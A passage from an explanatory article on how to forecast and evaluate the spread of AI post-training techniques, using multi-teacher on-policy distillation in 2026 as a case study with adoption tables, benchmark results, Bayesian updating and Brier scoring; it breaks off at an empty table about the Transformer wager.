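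**Replicated comparisons at equal compute** would confirm the claim if independent groups found that the technique beat a well-tuned alternative, starting from the same model and at several sizes, with the teachers' compute included. They would refute it if the advantage disappeared under those conditions. *H-OPD* (2026) includes the teachers' compute in its comparison. Its method has two teachers grade each of the student's answers, which takes more compute than using one, so the researchers compared methods at the same total compute. They found that faster learning made up for the compute the second teacher used. However, they were testing their own method and made this comparison on a single visual mathematics test, so other groups still need to repeat it.

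Such comparisons mislead when researchers tune their own method more carefully than its rival, as Wen and colleagues found with optimizers. They can also leave out the compute used to train the teachers, as the Qwen team's comparison did.

One test of the claim is whether rivals drop their own methods for the new technique. DeepSeek did this between December 2025 and April 2026. For V3.2, it merged six specialists through SFT and then ran one large round of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks. For V4, it replaced that round with MOPD. A company that gives up a working method has probably compared it with the replacement, even if it doesn't publish the comparison. More switches like this would support the claim, and an adopter returning to its old method would be strong evidence against it.

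But a developer may switch for reasons other than quality. Lambert and Timbers point out that separate teams can build specialists in parallel, which helps a large organisation even if the final model is no better. Reports can also exaggerate a switch. DeepSeek's specialists still learn through reinforcement learning, so distillation has not replaced it there.

**Developers keep the technique in their next model.** When they plan that model, they know what the technique cost and where it failed. It is a good sign if several developers keep the technique while rebuilding the rest of their recipe, and a bad sign if they drop it after one model. However, developers may also keep a technique out of inertia. Lambert says that a recipe is hard to rebuild from scratch and expects the current type to last for years. The Allen Institute kept direct preference optimization in Olmo 3 after most leading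 developers had dropped it, and Lambert attributes the recipe's similarity to the previous one largely to the organisation not having changed much.

*MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes using MOPD to train a model with only 0.3 billion parameters, built to run on a device such as a phone. The specialists cover code, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions. Together with Nemotron 3 Ultra, this shows that developers find MOPD practical at very different sizes. To confirm that it is also better than an alternative, they would need to compare the two at each size. If MOPD had no advantage at one end of the range, a claim that it is better for all models would be wrong.

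A technique used across tiers can also serve different purposes in each. The four specialists in the MNN model share an origin and an architecture, so the purpose of MOPD there is to combine their skills. The Qwen team used on-policy distillation to pass skills from large models to small ones. Success at one of these tasks is only weak evidence that the technique will succeed at the other.

**Support in training software.** Zhang lists several public tools that support on-policy distillation, including VeRL, Hugging Face's TRL, ModelScope's SWIFT and Thinking Machines' Tinker. Support makes a technique easier to adopt, but adding it takes little work. Timbers says that a team with a working reinforcement-learning program needs only a few changes. Figures for how many training runs use the feature would be much better evidence than the fact that a tool offers it. If a tool's maintainers removed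 the feature because too few people used it, that would count against the claim. Switching the feature on also doesn't guarantee that a run uses on-policy distillation. According to Zhang, one version of SWIFT falls back to text the student didn't write unless a particular companion program is running.

Paper counts are weak evidence about whether a technique will dominate. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) covers a large and fast-growing literature, and by June 2026 Zhang could cite three earlier surveys or overviews of the subject. A rising share of papers from companies that train and release models would mildly support the claim, and a falling share would mildly count against it. But researchers have more to write about when a technique often fails than when it works, and much of this literature is about failures and repairs. A count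 would also include untried ideas, such as the two new variants that Zhang's survey proposes and labels as hypotheses.

This order applies to claims about a technique's merit. If the forecast is only about what share of developers will use the technique, a list of who uses it is better evidence than any experiment, but such lists have a serious gap.

### What developers don't disclose

Developers of closed models rarely describe their training in detail, so a count of users is really a count among companies that publish. The latest edition of the main survey of this problem is from December 2025. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they make public. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. Part of that fall may come from stricter indicators, but those on training methods had barely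 changed, and disclosure fell there too:

| Information about the flagship model | Companies that disclose it |
|---|---|
| The stages of training and the aim of each | roughly half, fewer than before |
| The models it derives from, such as a distillation teacher | 7 of 13 |
| Code for training it | 1 of 13 (IBM) |

In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored at most 3 out of 34 on disclosing how they build their models. 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. NVIDIA and Microsoft declined but later published recipes for their 2026 models, so companies that decline aren't always secretive about training.

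A second study shows how much the choice of sample matters. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) examined 41 model releases, nearly all chosen because the developer had published an official report or paper. Developers disclosed the stages of pretraining for all 41 releases and its objectives for 37. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because the second covered only pretraining, but a sample drawn from published reports will naturally favor developers who are open about their methods.

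Islam and Zaman also found that developers often disclose less about a new release than about the one before it. In 24 such comparisons, the disclosure score fell 11 times and rose 6 times. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 out of 24 to 3 over six releases. A forecaster who expects to check DeepSeek's use of a technique in 2027 therefore can't assume that its reports will still be detailed enough.

Developers may also publish technical reports late or not at all. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google released its report for Gemini 2.5 after a significant delay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly concludes that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build most of the advanced models.

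A forecaster can at least calculate how much the silence matters:

lowest possible share = known users ÷ all developers

highest possible share = (known users + silent developers) ÷ all developers

Suppose a forecast says that more than half of the 20 developers on a list will use a technique. Only 8 of them publish their recipes, and 6 of those 8 (75%) use it. Because the other 12 don't publish theirs, the share of all 20 could be anywhere from 30% to 90%, so the forecast can't be resolved.

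Developers that don't publish their training methods may differ from those that do. Companies that publish also read each other's reports, which may make their recipes unusually similar. A closed developer may have adopted a technique before anyone published it, or tried it and moved on. The sample forecast for MOPD counts silence as "no", which guarantees an answer, but the forecast could fail simply because adopters stopped publishing. A forecaster could instead limit the claim to developers that publish, as long as nobody quotes the result as a fact about the whole industry.

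### Fashion and stretched names

Developers sometimes adopt or drop a technique without good evidence. In the podcast, Timbers notes that NVIDIA reported large gains for Nemotron 3 Super from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage that had gone out of fashion. He suspects that developers changed some recipes because of fashion rather than rigorous ablations. Lambert adds, half seriously, that people who still use direct preference optimization "will be looked down upon", even though it may be an efficient choice for a team starting out.

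Timbers also mentions that the reports on Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 give opposite advice about temperature, which controls how varied a model's attempts are during reinforcement learning. One recommends starting high and lowering it, and the other the reverse. Each may be right for its own model, or the choice may not matter much. Either way, if another developer copied one of these settings, the count of users would rise, but there would be no new evidence that the setting works.

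When developers copy each other, a forecast that a technique will be widely adopted is more likely to come true, but its coming true is weaker evidence that the technique is good. If ten companies adopt MOPD because DeepSeek did, the number of developers using it rises by ten, but the evidence for its merit is still roughly one company's judgement.

The name of a technique can also be ambiguous. Lambert calls the word "distillation" "horribly overloaded", since it covers both copying a rival's closed model and merging a company's own specialists. Zhang finds that one label can cover methods that work differently, and that methods with different labels can change the same part of training. *Composing What Each Teacher Learned* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) describes two uses of "MOPD". It can mean that several teachers grade the same answer and the training program combines their grades,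 or that each prompt goes to a single specialist.

The difference affects results. Xu and colleagues tested a variant that transfers only what each teacher learned in post-training, not the preferences it inherited from its base model. The variant was particularly useful when several teachers' grades were combined on the same text, but it did about as well as the ordinary method when the teachers took turns. Success in one setting is therefore not automatically evidence for the other.

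If a forecast identifies a technique only by name, people can later apply that name to whatever became popular and count the forecast as correct. A technique can also spread under a new name, and the judge may miss it. The sample forecast therefore describes a procedure and doesn't require a report to use the term MOPD.

### Updating on new evidence

A forecaster who has settled the wording can state a probability and revise it with Bayes' rule. Suppose the forecaster starts at 0.5 for the MOPD forecast. Then a large developer drops its own method and adopts MOPD. The forecaster judges that such news had a 60% chance of appearing if the forecast is going to come true and a 20% chance if it isn't, so it is three times as likely in the first case:

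new probability = (0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75

The same calculation is easier with odds. A probability of 0.5 is odds of 1 to 1. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 3 to 1, which is a probability of 0.75.

The factor of 3 is a judgement, and its size should depend on the quality of the evidence. If another research paper about MOPD is only 1.1 times as likely to appear when the forecast will come true as when it won't, it should move the forecaster's probability from 0.5 to only 0.52. The factor for a developer's silence may be close to 1, because closed developers stay silent about most techniques whether or not they use them.

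A forecaster can easily count the same evidence several times. Suppose three developers switch to MOPD, and one switch alone would multiply the odds by 3. If each switch is separate evidence, the three together multiply the odds by 27, which raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.96. But if the second and third developers were going to copy the first whatever happened later, their switches add almost no evidence about whether the forecast will come true, and the probability should stay near 0.75. All three switches still count towards the six adopters the forecast requires, so the forecaster has to keep that tally separate from the evidence about what other developers will do.

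### Scoring the forecast

When the date arrives, the Brier score measures how far the probability was from the outcome, with 1 for a forecast that came true and 0 for one that didn't:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

A lower score is better. A forecaster who said 0.75 would score (0.75 − 1)² = 0.0625 if the forecast comes true and (0.75 − 0)² = 0.5625 if it doesn't. Someone who said 0.5 would score 0.25 either way.

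Because the error is squared, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If the true chance is 75%, a forecaster who says 0.75 can expect an average score of 0.1875. One who exaggerates to 0.95 can expect a worse average of 0.2275, because a miss at that forecast scores 0.9025.

A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since a sensible 75% forecast fails a quarter of the time. The usual test over many forecasts is calibration, which means that about 75% of the things a person gave a 75% chance should happen. But calibration alone isn't skill. If half of all new techniques succeed, a person who says 50% every time will be perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts won't help anyone choose between techniques. A skilled forecaster also gives higher probabilities to the techniques that succeed, which brings their average Brier score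 below that of someone who only knows the general success rate.

Telling a calibrated forecaster from an overconfident one takes many forecasts. Suppose someone makes eight independent forecasts at 75%. Even if the forecaster is calibrated, there is an 11% chance that four or fewer come true. If the real chance of each was only 50%, there is still a 14% chance that six or more come true, a success rate of at least 75%. With 100 forecasts, a calibrated forecaster would usually see between about 66 and 84 come true, which is enough to tell 75% from 50%.

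Few people have made close to 100 dated forecasts about training techniques, and a public bet, such as the wager on whether Transformers will keep their lead, adds only one outcome. The forecasts are also rarely independent. Someone who predicted in 2026 that MOPD would spread to NVIDIA, to small models and into standard software made three forecasts that were likely to succeed or fail together.

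## Multi-teacher on-policy distillation in 2026 as a test case

MOPD is unusually easy to track because its name comes from a single report in January 2026 and many of its users have described what they did. Their accounts show how far it has spread among developers that publish, but there is less evidence that it beats the alternatives.

### The problem it solves

A general-purpose model needs reinforcement learning in many fields, and training in one can damage another. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), which introduced multi-teacher on-policy distillation and came from the Chinese company Xiaomi, calls this the "see-saw" effect. Updates from different fields interfere with each other when a developer trains the model on all of them in one run, and training on one field after another can erode what the model learned earlier.

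A single run is also awkward for a large organisation. The mathematics team and the coding team have to share settings and a timetable, and if one field's training goes wrong, everybody restarts. MOPD lets each team train its own model, then combines the results:

1. The developer fine-tunes a base model on a broad set of examples (SFT).
2. Each team takes a copy and trains it with reinforcement learning in one field. These copies are the specialists, and they don't change after this step.
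3. Another copy of the SFT model becomes the student. It writes an answer to each prompt in a mixture drawn from all the fields.
4. The training program sends each answer to the specialist in that field, which computes the probability it would have given to each of the student's tokens.
5. The program adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the specialist's, and the updated student writes new answers.

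Training minimises the reverse KL between student and teacher, as in ordinary on-policy distillation. The only difference is that the teacher changes with the prompt.

Many developers score only the token the student wrote, using log(p ÷ q), where p is the specialist's probability for that token and q is the student's. If q is 0.5 and p is 0.0001, the score is about −8.5, and a few scores like that could dominate an update. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei et al., 2026), the method's main paper, therefore limits scores to between −5 and +5.

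They also tried comparing the specialist's 64 most probable tokens at each position, which needs a correction:

loss at one position = Σᵥ [q(v) × log(q(v) ÷ p(v)) − q(v) + p(v)]

Without the last two terms, the student could lower its loss by moving probability off those 64 tokens, since q × log(q ÷ p) is smallest when q is about 0.37 times p. With them, the loss is smallest when q equals p. The versions with and without these terms performed about equally well.

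The specialists run on separate hardware and grade each answer as soon as the student finishes it. Ma and colleagues found that the grading added almost no time, because the student was still writing other answers.

### The inventors' comparison

Ma and colleagues, several of whom work at Xiaomi, compared MOPD with the main alternatives on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Every method started from the same SFT version and covered mathematics, following instructions and fixing software. The last column of the table puts the three fields on one scale, where 0 is the starting model's level and 1 is the specialists' level.

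| Method | Mathematics | Instructions | Software | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 63.4% | 35.8% | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning, one field after another | 55.2% | 86.5% | 47.8% | 0.775 |
| SFT on the specialists' text | 57.5% | 87.2% | 45.8% | 0.824 |
| Arithmetic on the specialists' parameters | 56.7% | 87.0% | 48.8% | 0.857 |
| Reinforcement learning, all fields mixed | 58.2% | 84.8% | 48.8% | 0.882 |
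| MOPD | 58.4% | 85.9% | 50.4% | 0.937 |
| Three separate specialists | 59.2% | 87.0% | 51.2% | 1 |

Training on the fields one after another clearly produced the see-saw. Mathematics came second, and the model's mathematics score fell while it was learning to fix software. But training on all the fields together worked fairly well. MOPD beat that approach by 0.2 points in mathematics, 1.1 in instruction following and 1.6 in software.

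More than half of MOPD's overall lead over mixed training comes from the software test. Its lead there is 1.6 points, or eight of the 500 tasks. The researchers ran each task only once, and chance alone can easily move a score near 50% by 2 points. The lead over SFT on the specialists' text is more convincing, at 4.6 points or 23 tasks. The results are therefore decent evidence for training the student on text it writes itself, but only weak evidence against mixed reinforcement learning. Three fields may also be too few to show the interference that developers see with ten or more.

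MOPD reached the specialists' level after about 25,000 attempts in instruction following and 30,000 in software, while mixed training needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each field to get close. But MOPD's count leaves out the specialists' own training, which took 150,000 to 175,000 attempts per field. With those included, MOPD didn't need fewer attempts overall. Its practical advantage is that the specialists can be trained in parallel.

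Xiaomi then used the full recipe on MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters. The student matched or beat the relevant specialist on five of seven tests and fell short by 2.2 and 0.8 points on the other two. This shows that MOPD works on a large model, but Ma and colleagues report no results for other methods at that size, so we can't tell whether MOPD works better than the alternatives.

### A better teacher made the student worse

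Ma and colleagues also replaced their mathematics specialist with the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, a model from outside the recipe that is much stronger at mathematics. The student scored 45.6% on the 2025 AIME and 51.6% on the 2026 AIME, no better on average than before MOPD. When they compared 64 tokens at a time instead of one, training collapsed and both scores fell below 1%.

The student and the outside teacher disagreed too much from the start. Their reverse KL began at about 0.19 nats per token, compared with 0.04 for the specialist trained from the student's own SFT checkpoint. This matches Li and colleagues' findings on teachers with a different style of reasoning. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-Uni* (NVIDIA, 2026) reports a similar result from early experiments, in which Kimi K2.6 made a worse teacher than a weaker Nemotron model. Kimi tokenizes text and formats its reasoning differently.

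Repeating the procedure did help when Ma and colleagues trained new mathematics and instruction specialists from the finished student. Distilling these specialists back into the student raised its overall score from 0.937 to 0.986.

### How much Nemotron 3 Ultra recovered

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) gives the most detailed results from a large released model. Ultra has 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, and was trained by two rounds of multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD) from more than ten specialists. Recovery is the share of the specialist's lead over the student that distillation closed.

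| Test | Before MOPD | After MOPD | Specialist | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (command line) | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 172.7% |
| Multi-Challenge (long conversations) | 60.3 | 63.8 | 63.3 | 116.7% |
| TauBench Telecom (customer service) | 82.7 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 90.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 65.8 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 88.1% |
| GDPVal (office work) | 28.9 | 46.7 | 49.5 | 86.4% |
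| OmniScience (not inventing answers) | 46.3 | 78.7 | 87.0 | 79.6% |
| IFBench (instructions) | 78.4 | 81.7 | 83.0 | 71.7% |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 31.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 | 67.0% |
| IMOAnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 84.5 | 88.6 | 92.5 | 51.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 87.4 | 89.0 | 92.4 | 32.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 16.9% |

The percentages need some care because on Multi-Challenge the specialist led by only 3 points, so half a point changes the recovery by 17 percentage points. On Terminal Bench, the student beat its specialist by 4 points. NVIDIA found much of that improvement in data-science tasks and thinks the office-work specialist may have contributed.

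MOPD did well where a specialist makes better choices among steps the student already takes, such as which tool to use or when to say it doesn't know. It did badly on Humanity's Last Exam, where the reasoning specialist had improved largely through SFT on a lot of text written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the student had never seen. When a student rarely writes the right line of reasoning, the specialist has little useful text to grade.

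A small controlled experiment supports this explanation. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) trained four models on invented tasks. When the teacher had a skill the students lacked, the students' accuracy rose from almost zero to over 95%. When the answers depended on facts the students had never learned, no student got much past 30%.

### Specialists from different pipelines merge badly

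NVIDIA's teams developed many of Ultra's specialists in parallel, each with its own SFT data. Those specialists then reasoned differently from the student, and a plain MOPD merge gave poor results. To address this, NVIDIA added a short warm-up round of SFT on text like the specialists' before the student started generating its own.

| Test | Starting student | MOPD alone | MOPD after warm-up | Specialist |
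|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPVal | 28.9 | 35.3 | 46.7 | 49.5 |
| BrowseComp | 31.0 | 33.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.6 | 26.3 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

MOPD alone recovered 31% of the gap on GDPVal and 10% on BrowseComp. The 86% and 67% in the longer table are therefore joint results of SFT and MOPD. NVIDIA doesn't give scores for the student after the warm-up and before MOPD, so SFT alone may have produced much of the gain. Ultra's results therefore add little evidence on the question Timbers raised, which is how much better on-policy distillation is than SFT on the same specialists' text.

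This also weakens the organisational case for the method, because teams can work in parallel only if they first agree on a common starting point. Lambert, discussing the finding on Interconnects, suspects that keeping the specialists aligned could become an "organizational nightmare". Timbers recalls a paper that proposed another remedy, in which the student stays close to a specialist by learning from its early versions before its final one. Lambert would like NVIDIA to release the specialists and the unfinished student, which would let outsiders test these ideas without training ten models themselves.

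### Who has adopted it

Most of the adopters since August are specialised models. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that reads documents, *JoyInside-VLM-Agent* (2026) one that controls devices, and *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) one that assesses medical risk. *M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026) is an open recipe for reasoning about images and text. The table lists them alongside the large general models.

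| Release | Date | MOPD? | How the developer combined skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash (Xiaomi) | December 2025, report in January 2026 | Yes | About six specialists |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | Not mentioned | Joint reinforcement learning on text and images |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu) | February 2026 | Disputed | Reinforcement learning in stages, with distillation across stages |
| Nemotron 3 Super (NVIDIA) | March 2026 | No | Successive rounds of reinforcement learning |
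| DeepSeek V4 | April 2026 | Yes | More than ten specialists |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (NVIDIA) | June 2026 | Yes | More than ten specialists, two rounds |
| MAI-Thinking-1 (Microsoft) | June 2026 | No | Three specialists merged by SFT, then more reinforcement learning |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | Yes | Nine specialists |
| Motif 3 | August 2026 | Yes | Seven specialists |
| Pistis, 9 billion | September 2026 | Unclear | On-policy distillation, perhaps from one teacher |
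| Pistis, 27 billion | September 2026 | No | Reinforcement learning only |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super (NVIDIA) | October 2026 | Yes | Six specialists, two rounds |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning (NVIDIA) | October 2026 | No | SFT, then RLVR |
| OvisOCR3 | October 2026 | Yes | Five specialists |
| JoyInside-VLM-Agent | October 2026 | Yes | Text and vision specialists |
| LingSante MedGuard | November 2026 | Yes | Each case goes to one specialist |
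| M3OPD-Reasoner | November 2026 | Yes | One specialist per field |

The entries for DeepSeek V4, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MAI-Thinking-1 follow Lambert and Timbers's reading of the developers' reports. Their June survey covers the recipes for those four models, MiMo-V2-Flash and Nemotron 3 Ultra. Three of the six recipes used MOPD, or four if GLM-5's last stage counts as MOPD.

Researchers disagree about whether GLM-5 counts as an adopter of multi-teacher on-policy distillation. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists it as one. *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation* (2026) treats GLM-5's method as a related one, because its purpose is to restore abilities that the model lost between training stages.

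In July, Kimi K3 raises the share of models using MOPD from three of six to four of seven, or five of seven if GLM-5 is included. The change is larger when counting developers, because Moonshot was already one of the six and had been counted as not using MOPD. Four of the six developers now use it, or five if Zhipu is included, and Microsoft is the only one that clearly does not.

Two outside accounts of Moonshot's technical report, the notes by Diogenes / Oratis and *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, agree that K3 had nine specialists. Moonshot trained one for each combination of three fields (general, agentic and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort. It therefore also used MOPD to merge models that reason for different lengths of time, which was not the method's original purpose.

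Moonshot's switch is better evidence than another new adopter would be, because the company already had a working recipe to compare with. NVIDIA's decision to keep MOPD in its next generation is also useful evidence. But neither company has published a comparison with mixed reinforcement learning at full size, so the evidence is still only their judgement.

The rows after July can't be used to estimate what share of the industry uses MOPD. Developers that use MOPD usually name it, which makes their reports easy to find, but developers that train some other way have no reason to mention it. The six adopters in those rows could therefore be part of a small minority or of a large majority that includes nearly every developer.

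Further adoption is likely because training software supports the method. NVIDIA's *Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation (MOPD)* documents it as a setting in the company's public training library, and verl's *On-Policy Distillation (OPD)* explains how to send each example to the right specialist.

### Convergence, not a flow from large to small

Although the method is called distillation, most of the recipes in the table don't move ability from a large model into a smaller one, because the specialists are the same size as the student. Xiaomi's specialists began as copies of the SFT model that also became the student, and NVIDIA started Ultra's specialists from Ultra's own checkpoints. The experiment with the outside teacher suggests why developers do this. So the spread of MOPD is mainly companies converging on a way to combine skills, and it is little help in forecasting how soon a small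 model will match a large one.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's October report, describes both processes. Super has 120 billion parameters and Lightning has 30 billion. Ability passed from large models to small ones before post-training, when NVIDIA trained each model on a trillion tokens with soft labels from the next larger Nemotron 3 base model. Super learned from Nemotron 3 Ultra, and Lightning learned from Nemotron 3 Super.

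MOPD came much later and only in Super. Its main specialists branched off from the student after the 120th update of the student's reinforcement learning. NVIDIA's largest model, Ultra, got MOPD in June, and its mid-sized model, Super, got it in October. The previous Super, which NVIDIA (2026) released on 11 March, did not use MOPD. The technique moved down one tier in four months, but Ultra didn't act as the teacher in Super's MOPD stage.

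Super's MOPD took 70 updates and about 56,000 answers, while training the model's reasoning specialist alone had taken 80 updates and about 328,000. Reinforcement learning still produces most of the new ability, and MOPD is the comparatively short step that combines it in one model.

NVIDIA also saw a form of the see-saw within MOPD. Some of Super's scores peaked within a few updates and then declined while others were still rising, so it split the work into two rounds, starting with the fields that improved fastest. In the second round, it replaced the agentic and reasoning specialists with a frozen copy of the student to limit the student's drift in those fields. It also softened the penalties by mixing the specialist's probabilities, weighted at 20%, with the student's own, weighted at 80%. The worst possible score for a token is then log 0.8, or −0.22, instead of something like −8.5.

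### Which small models use it

The clearest case of MOPD from large teachers to a small student is OvisOCR3. Its developers trained five specialists with 4 billion parameters, each for one kind of document task, and distilled them into a student with 0.8 billion. This student did better when training compared several candidate tokens than when it scored only the token the student wrote. NVIDIA found the reverse with Ultra, especially on command-line tasks. The OvisOCR3 paper suggests that a very small student may need the extra information. The MNN-Pocket model is even smaller, at 0.3 billion parameters, but its specialists share the student's architecture.

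Both are narrow or very small models built for a particular use. Among small general-purpose models, adoption is mixed. Nemotron 3 Nano didn't use MOPD, but it came out before anyone had published a recipe. Lightning didn't use it either, even though it came out alongside a larger model in the same family that did. NVIDIA gives Lightning a "lighter" post-training pipeline and doesn't say why. A text-only model with less specialist training may have fewer skills to merge, or the company may have judged the gain too small to justify the extra work.

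*Pistis Technical Report* (2026) shows the opposite pattern. Its 9-billion-parameter models combine on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning, while its 27-billion-parameter models use reinforcement learning alone. That fits the older use of distillation, in which a small model learns from a stronger one, and Pistis may use only one teacher. In one test on geometry problems, on-policy distillation did only slightly better than supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's text, scoring 65.7% compared with 65.4%.

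This evidence suggests that MOPD is less useful for small models, because their developers can often get more from a large teacher than from merging several small ones. It doesn't establish a size below which MOPD stops working.

### Two forecasts from June 2026

Lambert made two predictions in the podcast that goes with the June survey. He predicted that the recipe's current shape will last on the order of years, because developers can adjust its parts but find it hard to rebuild the whole recipe from scratch. He also predicted that Microsoft will next train finer-grained specialists and "see if they need to switch" to on-policy distillation.

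The evidence so far supports the first. Moonshot adopted the new shape in July, and NVIDIA kept it in October. But those events cover less than half a year, and a forecast of "years" would look good now even if the recipe disappeared in 2027. R1's recipe also seemed settled, and others had followed it for only about a year when MOPD appeared.

Much depends on what counts as the shape. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) replaces the usual scores with +1 where the specialist gives a token a higher probability than the student does and −1 where it gives a lower one, with comparable or better results. The paper then has every specialist guide every answer, so prompts no longer need to be matched to specialists. If developers took up both changes, almost nothing of the original formula would remain, but they would still be training specialists separately and merging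 them. Lambert's reasoning is about how hard it is to rebuild a whole pipeline, so changes like these should count as adjustments.

A fair test would be to check the flagship models that Xiaomi, DeepSeek, NVIDIA and Moonshot release by June 2028. If at least three of the four companies had stopped merging separately trained specialists, for instance by going back to one mixed run, the broad forecast would be wrong. If they still merged specialists but used SFT to do it, the broad forecast would hold, but the narrower one about MOPD would be wrong. That is a real possibility, given how much of Ultra's improvement depended on the warm-up.

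The Microsoft forecast is still open. The later releases in the table all come from other developers, so they aren't evidence of what Microsoft will do. The published recipe for a successor to MAI-Thinking-1 could settle the part about specialists. It would confirm that part if it used more than three specialists, each with a narrower field than before, and refute it if it used three or fewer with broad fields.

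The part about on-policy distillation is harder to refute. Microsoft could try the method, find no benefit and never mention it, and Lambert would still have been right that it would "see". Unless Microsoft published its results, outsiders would only know if it adopted the method. A published trial in which the method failed to beat Microsoft's own SFT merge would be more useful evidence than several new adopters in the table, because no adopter has yet released a full-size comparison of this kind.

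## How earlier forecasts about techniques turned out

MOPD is the fourth standard post-training recipe since 2022. The previous three lasted between six months and a little over two years, which gives forecasters a rough base rate for how long MOPD might last.

### How long post-training recipes last

OpenAI published its InstructGPT recipe in March 2022, eight months before it released ChatGPT. The developer first fine-tunes the model on answers that people wrote. People then compare pairs of the model's answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model to predict which answer a person would prefer. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Meta repeated these steps several times for Llama 2, released in July 2023, using one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety.

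A year later, Meta dropped reinforcement learning when it trained Llama 3. In each of six rounds, the model wrote several answers to every prompt, and the reward model picked the best. Meta trained the model on these with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then applied direct preference optimization (DPO).

DPO trains a model on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more probable and the other less so, compared with a frozen copy of the model from before this training. It needs no reward model in the training loop, and the model doesn't have to write new answers as it learns. Rafailov and colleagues, who proposed it in 2023, used this loss:

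loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(good) ÷ r(good)) − log(p(bad) ÷ r(bad))])

Here p is the model's probability for a whole answer, r is the frozen copy's, β sets how strongly the model is kept close to the copy, and σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)). At the start p equals r, so the loss is log 2, or 0.693. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of the good answer and halving that of the bad one lowers the loss to 0.626.

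DPO's time at the front was short. In Interconnects' podcast, Timbers says it began to disappear from the leading recipes with DeepSeek's R1, and that most developers moved human preferences into the rewards for reinforcement learning instead. Dating each recipe from the model that made it prominent gives this history:

| Recipe | Began with | Gave way to | Lasted | Why developers moved on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
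| Reward model and reinforcement learning | InstructGPT, March 2022 | Llama 3, July 2024 | 28 months | DPO was simpler |
| SFT and DPO | Llama 3, July 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 6 months | Large-scale RLVR gave much better reasoning |
| Large-scale RLVR | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | MiMo-V2-Flash, January 2026 | 12 months | Training on many fields at once made them interfere |
| Specialists merged by MOPD | MiMo-V2-Flash, January 2026 | | 11 months so far | |

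That is three changes in 57 months, or one every 19 months. If changes came at random at this rate, the current recipe would have a 28% chance of lasting another two years (exp(−24 ÷ 19)). But three changes are too few to estimate the rate precisely. At half the rate the chance would be 53%, and at double the rate 8%. This history is evidence against Lambert's forecast that the present shape will last for years, but it doesn't make the forecast unreasonable.

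The dates also make the shifts between techniques look neater than they were. They come from developers that publish their methods, and Interconnects notes that closed companies were still using many stages of reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2024. The Allen Institute kept using DPO through 2025. The training of Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, from June 2026, is closer to R1's than to the MOPD recipes.

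Parts of a recipe can stay in use after the whole recipe has been replaced. All four recipes include SFT, and developers now use R1-style reinforcement learning to train the specialists that MOPD merges. But Lambert points out that even the surviving parts have changed. People wrote the example answers for InstructGPT, whereas models now write most of the examples used in SFT. A forecaster in 2022 could have been right that SFT would survive but wrong that companies would keep paying people to write most of the examples.

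### The transformer wager

The Transformer dates from 2017 and has lasted far longer than any of these recipes. In 2022, professors Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech and Jonathan Frankle of Harvard made a public bet on whether it would keep its lead. According to *Is attention all you need?*, a page on the play-money prediction market Manifold, the bet is on whether a "Transformer-like model" will still hold the state of the art in most benchmarked language tasks on 1 January 2027. Frankle bet that one will, and Rush bet against it.

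Rush expected to lose. In an October 2022 podcast interview with Potts (2022), Rush described preparing a talk on how Transformers had changed in five years and concluding that nothing important had changed. The advances were in data and training, and code from 2017 still looked much like current code. Rush was interested in a different design, a state-space model called S4, which carries a running summary forward as an LSTM does.

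Rush was pessimistic mostly because even a better design would be hard to adopt. Training a very large model takes years of planning, so developers avoid risky changes. Chip makers then build hardware that suits Transformers, which makes other designs even harder to try. Rush called it a bet on the sociology of science as much as on language processing, and took the "no" side out of optimism that a researcher with a small budget could still come up with something new. The side a person takes in a public bet may therefore not reflect what they believe.

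Users of Metaculus, a forecasting site that scores them for accuracy, have put probabilities on a similar question, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art*, which will_aldred and elifland posted in May 2024.

| Date | Site | Probability that Transformers still lead | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
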